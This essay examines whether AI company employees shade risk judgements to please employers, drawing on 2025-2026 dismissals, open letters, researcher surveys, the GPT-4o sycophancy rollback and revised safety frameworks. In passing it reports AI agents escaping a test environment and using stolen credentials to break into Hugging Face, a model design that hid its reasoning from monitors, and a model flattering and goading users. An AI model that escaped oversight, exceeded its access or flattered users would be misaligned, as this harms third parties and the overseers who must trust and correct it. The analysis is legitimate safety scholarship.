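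The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In an internal farewell message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company (TechBriefly, 2026). Wired, which first reported the message, also cited people who said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy and preferred favourable findings.

OpenAI replied that its economists did rigorous work and that it had expanded the team's remit. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions to the problems rather than only publish papers about them. A company can sincerely hold that view, but the view also gives it a respectable reason to delay any paper about a problem that has no solution yet.

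Cunningham's complaint describes an early stage of collective sycophancy, in which researchers learn which findings their employer welcomes. The public record includes no paper that OpenAI blocked and no conclusion that an economist changed. Cunningham also studied the economy, not the danger of a particular model, so release decisions did not depend on his work.

A company can also steer research through its budget. TechBriefly reports that OpenAI refused or cut back requests for resources from researchers working on projects other than language models. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company remained committed to long-term foundational research. Every company has to choose which projects to fund, and these choices needn't change anyone's findings.

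In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT, partly because she doubted the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company told the Journal that her departure had nothing to do with any concern she had raised. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises the dispute.

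The order of events fits retaliation but doesn't establish it. Many employees of a large company object to some product, and a few of them will later lose their jobs for unrelated reasons. It would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and what happened to other people who opposed the plan, but OpenAI hasn't published any of this.

### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

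In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the breach and its aftermath. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

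The trouble seems to have begun on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, a private messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Some of the messages had been set to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

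OpenAI said the safety researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust that its work requires. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a later statement in which the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described to Fortune a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but did not specify them.

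Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October with an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source of the article and argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own attempts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that people can't monitor. They also say that rumours about their dismissal included an allegation, never raised with them, about a memo to the board.

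Their individual accounts differ, and so do the reasons they say they were given:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- **Wang** says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department did not do so. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
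- **Balesni** had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models open to monitoring. He says that he worked with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests as a corporation.

The dispute over Korbak may be narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI could have approved of his talking to METR and still objected to how he did it or what he shared. But the company calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues describe rules that were still taking shape. A dated copy of the policy would largely settle that point. The disappearing messages are harder to interpret, because people use them both to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy. Evidence that could have cleared or implicated the three may also have been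 lost with the messages.

A real breach would not rule out retaliation either. Suppose half the employees at a company have broken a vague rule about messaging outsiders. If the security team searches only the phones of ten critics, it will find about five real offenders, all of them critics. But OpenAI had a reason to start with these three if few people both knew about Astra's design and spoke regularly to outside researchers. It would help to know whether colleagues who had done similar things kept their jobs, but that information is missing. The three say their conduct had been normal a month earlier.

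The letter also describes OpenAI favourably. The three dismissed employees write that until they were fired, "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. They count the Hugging Face investigation and the work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements. People whom a company has just fired have little reason to exaggerate its openness, so their account is fairly good evidence against a long-standing culture of telling leaders what they want to hear. However, their work put them in close contact with outsiders, and they were appealing to former colleagues and to officials whose help they wanted. Staff elsewhere in the company may have felt less free to disagree.

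The researchers and the company's leadership had publicly agreed about the risk. The letter quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning was fragile and getting worse. In the same month that it investigated the three, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the company wanted to silence a warning, its own leaders were partly repeating it. The dispute seems to have been more about who could discuss the details with whom than about the warning itself, though the two are hard to separate when outsiders need the details to check what the company says.

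The three also recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and write down how employees may work with external safety groups. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company, so this has not happened so far.

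They also said that the abrupt dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". She is also known inside the company for coining the term behind "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Seeing someone so prominent lose her job might well have made colleagues more careful. But nobody has published a survey or a count of internal reports from before and after 1 October, so the chilling effect remains the three researchers' inference.

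Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to say what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The deadline for answers was 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

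Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives had replied that the tests needed to move quickly for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter in August. As Constantin tells it, the employees gave their superiors unwelcome news, which is the opposite of what collective sycophancy predicts. The executives overruled them, or at least put speed first. It is unknown whether the employees softened their later warnings.

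Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

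### How common it is, and whether assessments changed

Contracts and dismissals can make it riskier for employees to speak out. OpenAI's exit papers put money at stake for people who were leaving, and the firings showed current staff that contact with outsiders could end a career, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds. Google and OpenAI parted with eight of the people named here between 2020 and 2026, but we can't tell from that number how often dissenters lose their jobs without knowing how many others objected and stayed. Eight departures would make dissent look very dangerous if 20 people raised serious concerns over those years, but if 2,000 did, dissenters might have been less likely to lose their jobs than other employees.

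The cases also come from the companies that journalists watch most closely. OpenAI appears in more of them than any other developer, which could mean that it treats critics worse, but could equally mean that its staff talk to reporters more or that it hires more people inclined to object. A company where nobody complained in public would be absent from this record, whether the reasons for that silence were good or bad.

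There is even less evidence that a risk assessment changed. The closest examples are the Google paper on recommendation systems and Meta's report on virtual reality, where a stated harm seems to have disappeared between versions. Neither assessed whether to release a frontier AI model. Korbak and colleagues do not allege that anyone at OpenAI told them to lower a rating or rewrite a system card.

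### Silence, false reports and missing records

An employee who keeps quiet under threat isn't necessarily being sycophantic. A tester who says nothing because she fears dismissal withholds her judgement, but she doesn't replace it with a more pleasing one, such as rating a risk "low" when she believes it is higher. A careful reader might notice that a panel of five has produced only four estimates, but would have no way to spot a false "low" among them.

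Threats can turn silence into a misleading estimate. If the company responds to a missing estimate by requiring every reviewer to submit a signed figure, a frightened tester may write down one that won't get her into trouble. She might also lower her figure without believing it, then come to believe it after defending it in several meetings. Removing the threat would then be too late to correct her estimate.

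Successful suppression is hard to study because it leaves little evidence. Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. At the first, four people have a serious worry about a model and half of them go public. At the second, 100 people have such a worry and only 2 percent of them go public. Outsiders see two complaints from each company. If the number of worried people at the second company doubles, and a well-publicised firing halves the share who speak, outsiders will still see two complaints from it.

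A fall in public complaints could result from better safeguards, a better internal channel that resolves worries early, or greater fear of speaking out. Journalists and lawmakers learn mainly of failed attempts at suppression, through someone who refused to sign an agreement, kept a copy of it or could afford to lose the money. These people may differ from their quieter colleagues in wealth and temperament as well as in how worried they are, so their views are a poor guide to what the others think.

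Drafts are among the few lasting traces that pressure to soften a paper can leave. Reuters could describe the changes to Google's paper on recommendation systems because an earlier draft still contained the warnings. If the researchers had anticipated what the reviewers wanted and written the positive version first, there would have been no earlier draft to compare it with.

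## What developers say about risk in surveys, open letters and resignations

In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies warned publicly that AI could develop beyond anyone's control, and some said it might kill everyone. These warnings are the strongest evidence against collective sycophancy, because if developers adjusted their judgements to suit their employers, outsiders should mostly hear reassurance from them. But the warnings show independence only if giving them risked displeasing someone with power over the employees.

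### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

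The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of people who signed the statement on its first day. The statement's website soon listed 1,171 signers, and the total had passed 1,300 by September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Some employees added blunter comments. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote under his own name that he worried efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with the pace of development.

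But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A junior employee who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her company's leaders, which she might do out of real concern, to please them, or both. The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 had criticised the companies' own conduct, and only four current OpenAI employees signed it, all anonymously. By the evening of 28 July 2026, 350 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Two years of rapid progress and the Hugging Face breach may explain much of that increase, but the increase also fits with people speaking more readily when their leaders agree with them.

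Mowshowitz also reproduces a count of signers by company that Andrew Trask made that evening using staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of those at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The share was highest at the company whose chief executive's name was near the top of the list. But Anthropic also presents itself as the most safety-minded of the three and probably attracts more worried people, which could explain the ranking. Knowing who signed before the leaders' names were visible would help test this. The lack of a signature is even harder to interpret, since some staff may have disagreed, while others never saw the statement or don't sign petitions.

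Readers can infer little from the statement's wording about how high any signer puts the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the wording "softpedaling". He objected to the opening claim that a better future "is not guaranteed", because in his view experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement was milder than the situation warranted but thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, because plainer wording would have lost signatures. If so, people who put the risk of disaster anywhere from 1 to 50 percent could have signed in good conscience.

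### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

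Two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The computer scientist Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

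Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements from the leading companies since 2023. Such departures can have mixed motives. According to Gizmodo, when the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, he wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises. His statement is weak evidence of how he judged any of the company's models.

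Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up that money is good evidence that his warning was sincere, though not that it was correct.

Hubinger and Marks tell us more about the pressure inside the company, because they still worked there. Hubinger announced that Anthropic had no plan for controlling its future product, a statement most firms would not welcome from a senior scientist. Marks wrote more generally that developers have no method that can robustly align their systems. Both posts are evidence that Anthropic's staff could speak frankly about danger, at least when they were senior and their chief executive had publicly expressed a similar worry. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers the following month in a dispute over how they had handled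 information.

The replies were less direct about Anthropic's conduct. Hubinger wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best". Marks named commercial incentives as one reason that developers continue despite the risk, but he was describing developers in general. Both may simply have disagreed with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility, though that charge is also the part of his post that an employee would have found most awkward to endorse.

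Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", though he had heard the same people express fear privately (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If he is right, leaders are frank with colleagues but tone down their views for outsiders, perhaps to keep investors and officials calm. The shift in stated opinion would then occur among the company's leaders rather than its testers. This is one person's account, and people also tend to speak more loosely in private than in interviews.

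### Surveys of company and university researchers

People choose whether to sign a statement or resign in public, so signatures and resignations can't show what a typical developer thinks. Surveys can give a better picture if they ask people in companies and universities the same questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey to do so. The team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysed answers came from about 4 percent of the people emailed.

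Only 3 percent of those who answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, and 11 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the figure for existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. Company researchers were more likely than university researchers, though, to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

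Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States between August and October 2024, drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Sixty percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those who worked at companies.

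A smaller survey asked directly about catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of 10 percent. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The comparable results from the three surveys are:

| Question or statement | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Named existential risk as their greatest worry | about 3% | about 3% |
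| Little or no confidence in companies' responsible use of AI | 39% | 60% |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 3.57 | 3.27 |
| "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" | 1.86 | 2.29 |

In the last two rows, Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than the academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but they also thought better of safety work. There were fewer than 20 of them, so either gap could easily be due to chance. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample stood out much more clearly, averaging 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated. Most of them had come through a single AI safety fellowship.

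Respondents at companies and universities differ most on Pew's question, which is about the conduct of companies rather than the dangers of the technology. Loyalty to an employer would be likely to affect answers to such a question. But people who distrust AI companies are also less likely to work for one, and people who work for one may have seen careful work that academics haven't. The survey has only one answer from each person, so it can't separate these explanations.

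None of the three surveys reports separate results for frontier AI companies. All three recruited many or most of their participants through papers and conferences, so they would miss employees whose work stays secret. The surveys also mostly predate the events that alarmed many developers in 2026.

The newest forecasts come from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. The published summary doesn't break down the answers by employer.

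Hubinger's estimate is far higher than the panel's, even though it is for a worse outcome. If working for an AI company always lowered estimates, we would not expect one of its senior scientists to be so much more worried than outside experts. He may know things that they don't, since company staff see models before release. But people who already fear extinction are also more likely to choose a career in alignment, so his estimate may reflect who takes such jobs more than the evidence inside the company.

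In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

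These results are compatible with the 3 percent that O'Donovan and colleagues found. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which already happen. An open-ended question about people's greatest worry can therefore make a common but secondary fear look rare. When asked directly about extinction, though, people may give a number even if they have hardly thought about it.

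### From general alarm to a particular model

A tester could agree with Hubinger that AI might kill everyone and still rate every model "low risk", because the belief is about AI in general and each rating is about one model. If a company released 20 models in a decade, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 percent.

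The two kinds of statement also have different consequences. A finding that next week's model has crossed a threshold could delay its launch, whereas a warning about the next decade delays nothing. Colleagues can argue over test results, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to reward or punish the person who made it. An employee could therefore be outspoken about the distant danger and still choose the milder of two defensible phrases in a system card.

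There is no direct evidence that Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff behave this way. People who publicly warn about extinction may well be willing to displease a product manager. But the public warnings of 2026 were mostly about the industry's direction, and the people who made them did not claim that any particular published assessment was wrong. The warnings are therefore stronger evidence that staff are not afraid to discuss AI risk at all than that they do not shade their assessments.

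### The belief that one's own company must lead

Marks said people keep building something they think could kill everyone because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. Coxon similarly thought that researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not call the safety work at either company fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he thought it inadequate to the pressure it was under.

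Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. *Pacing the Frontier* rests on the same reasoning, since its signers wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The dilemma can also explain behaviour that looks inconsistent. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had begun training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

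The argument can be put in numbers. Let an employee believe that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if her company keeps its lead and 15 percent if a rival takes over. If her company stopped and nobody took its place, development would slow down and the chance would be 3 percent. With *q* as the probability that a rival would take over, stopping gives an expected risk of

15*q* + 3(1 − *q*) percent.

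Continuing is safer if the risk from stopping exceeds 10 percent, which happens when *q* is above about 58 percent. Stopping would raise the risk to 12.6 percent if she thinks *q* is 80 percent, but lower it to 7.8 percent if she thinks *q* is 40 percent.

She can therefore be frank about the danger and still defer to her employer on the estimates that determine what the company should do, namely how quickly rivals would catch up and how much more reckless they are. Most employees can't test those estimates themselves. They depend on executives who talk to rivals and governments, and who have every reason to think their own company should stay ahead. A bias in *q* or in the 15 percent would have the same effect as a bias in the risk assessment, but it would not appear in any system card.

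People at several AI companies appear to believe that their own company is more responsible than its rivals. This is one reason to be suspicious of the belief, since only one company can be the most responsible. Nearly all of them could still be right in a weaker sense, because every company except the least responsible is more responsible than at least one rival. The relevant comparison is between the company and whoever would actually take its place.

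The belief may also be correct. AI companies do compete, and one that stopped alone might lose its influence over regulation and the industry's safety practices. Someone who joined Anthropic because she already accepted this argument isn't being sycophantic when she repeats it. It would be stronger evidence of sycophancy if employees adopted the argument after joining, or dropped it soon after leaving, without any new evidence about rivals. Coxon's view doesn't clearly fit either pattern. He still thinks his former colleagues are in a race, but he rejects the conclusion that private companies should decide how to run it.

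### Conformity towards alarm

Some critics think AI developers exaggerate the danger of AI because the people around them do. If Marks is right that senior staff are the most worried, a junior employee at Anthropic who wanted to please them would overstate the danger.

Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour companies already in the lead. Saying that a technology could end civilisation makes it sound valuable, and a company risks little by supporting a slowdown that may never happen. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a prospectus has to disclose risks, so some grim language is also a legal precaution.

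The commercial explanation can account for executives who talk about how powerful their next model will be, but it doesn't fit Coxon, who gave up his equity. It is also hard to see how Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence would attract investors. Axios reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them "increasingly spooked", which suggests the fear is sincere. But people can be sincerely frightened because everyone they respect is frightened. Axios also called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

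Another version of the charge concerns deference and funding within AI safety circles. AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading threat. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers think this influenced how the survey framed its questions about extinction. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told the magazine that more and more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda for the AI industry". O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, and they object to the survey asking researchers for a probability of extinction at all.

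Grace and colleagues tried to guard against some of these problems. They put differently worded questions to random subsets of participants and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The figure ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on the wording, but even the lowest is substantial. The funding is a reason to check the questions, which are public, but it can't easily explain why researchers with no tie to the movement answered as they did.

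Deference could nonetheless inflate estimates within a small community. Suppose 50 safety researchers have evidence that points to a 4 percent risk on average, and someone they admire says 30 percent. If each researcher moves halfway towards 30 percent, their average rises to 17 percent. Giving all 51 opinions equal weight would produce an average of about 4.5 percent. An outsider would see 50 experts who broadly agree and might not realise that half the weight in their estimates came from one person. This is the reverse of the earlier example of the chief executive's 1 percent, and it can happen without threats or money.

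The audience for a discussion of AI risk can be an even bigger source of distortion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard University gave a median estimate, before it began, of about 50 percent for the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment. That was ten times the median among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The questions were worded slightly differently and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend. People who work on AI safety have raised the same problem on online forums about surveys of their own leaders. Those who think advanced AI is far off have little reason to become leaders in AI safety, so the leaders' agreement that it is near is weaker evidence than it appears.

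Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff grasped the danger and OpenAI's mostly did not. Conformity could explain this difference if employees absorb their colleagues' outlook, since the same person might then become more worried at Anthropic and less worried at OpenAI. Alternatively, worried people may choose Anthropic. Some researchers, like Coxon, move between the companies, and comparing their risk estimates before and after the move could help distinguish the two explanations.

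### Who joins and who leaves

In one online discussion about why AI companies' employees seem calmer than their leaders, an OpenAI employee wrote that many people who fear extinction refuse to work there. He said that those who join anyway and care a great deal often become stressed and leave, usually because they feel unhappy or sidelined rather than because they are fired. He didn't think a taboo was needed to explain why the rest seldom argue about extinction, since for most people a job is just a job, and they think more about their pay, colleagues and families. This is one employee's impression, but a company could end up with a calm workforce in this way without pressuring anyone.

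Rapid growth can have a similar effect. If a company doubles in size every year, at least three quarters of its staff have joined within the past two years. If the founders joined because they feared AI and most later recruits came for interesting work and good pay, senior employees will be more worried than junior ones. That could explain the pattern Marks described even if seniority brings no extra information and nobody has changed their mind.

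In the example of the five reviewers, resignations lowered the panel's average about as much as shading did. A survey of an AI company's current staff has the same problem, because without earlier records it can't show what the average was before worried people left. Making the survey anonymous might reveal the shading, but it would still leave out the people who had gone.

A survey can also miss current employees who don't answer it. If researchers whose main fear is extinction had been half as likely as others to answer O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, their true share would be between 6 and 7 percent instead of the reported 3.

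Former employees can't fill the gap on their own, because they are a selected group too. People who leave over safety are more worried than those who stay, and those who explain their reasons to millions of readers are probably more worried still. A survey of Anthropic's staff the day after Coxon resigned would have included Hubinger and Marks but not him, so it would have shown slightly less worry than one taken the day before.

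## How companies' risk assessments and release decisions have turned out

Release decisions are a stronger test of whether a company skews its risk assessments than its general warnings about AI are, because holding back a finished model, or admitting that it has crossed a threshold, can cost the company months of sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several such decisions, in most cases after something went wrong.

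### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's review. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding. They also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for deception existed mainly to track progress. Experienced model designers then spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test,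 which compares how people rate and use two versions.

The automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for a while, but the release process didn't test for it. OpenAI therefore had only the testers' impressions as grounds for holding the update back. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this "was the wrong call".

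The users' ratings were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge whether it was an improvement. Both a more useful model and one that had learned to flatter would pass such a test. For example, if half of all candidate updates are real improvements, half only flatter, and users like 90 percent of each, the company can't use good ratings to distinguish them. If testers feel uneasy about 10 percent of the improvements and 60 percent of the updates that only flatter, then an update that makes them uneasy has an 86 percent chance of only flattering, up from 50 percent.

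Going by OpenAI's account, trust in test results explains the decision better than deference does. The testers reported their unease, the people making the decision knew about it, and OpenAI doesn't mention anyone changing an opinion to please a superior. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) read the episode the same way, and thought the biggest mistake was choosing automated tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks. The company as a whole could be said to have deferred to its users, whose approval brings in its revenue, but that stretches the idea of collective sycophancy, because no one changed their stated judgement.

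Deference could still have played a part that the account doesn't reveal. A tester who wanted to stop the launch might have chosen a phrase as mild as "slightly off" to avoid a fight. OpenAI also asked whether subjective impressions were enough to justify a delay, which put the burden of proof on the people with doubts. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same burden before the Challenger launch. It would help to know whether OpenAI ever released an update because testers liked it, even though users didn't. If so, the company was giving testers' impressions more weight when they favoured a launch.

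Georgetown Law's brief on the episode, by four former US officials, says it followed a year of cuts to safety work. About two weeks before the update, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The timing suggests these cuts may have contributed, but longer testing would not necessarily have caught a fault that none of the tests measured.

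OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It seems to have acted on that promise. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the model.

### Safety frameworks under competition

Ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presented this as a response to shifts among the leading developers and attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards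 more protective than the rival's.

The public announcement is a useful check because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause. The condition about overall risk is easier to satisfy than it sounds. If five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, the last to release can truthfully say that it is adding 2 points to a risk that already stands at 8 percent. Each of the others could say something similar about the risk that existed when it released. Together they would have created a 10 percent risk, even if every assessor's estimate was unbiased.

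The revision also dropped a risk category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The old category concerned large-scale persuasion rather than flattery, so keeping it would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update. But removing it means nobody has to rate a model on that risk before release, whatever they privately think.

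Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which was the first framework of this kind. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, matched them with levels of safeguards, and committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. A footnote let Anthropic relax its rules if competitors weren't following similar ones, and the second version of the policy broadened this exception. On 24 February 2026 the company released version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause, kept the safeguards already in force, and turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

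Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing the structure of its policy: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and no single company could meet the highest requirements. As an example of the last, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

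Biological risk is an example of the ambiguity Anthropic described. Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

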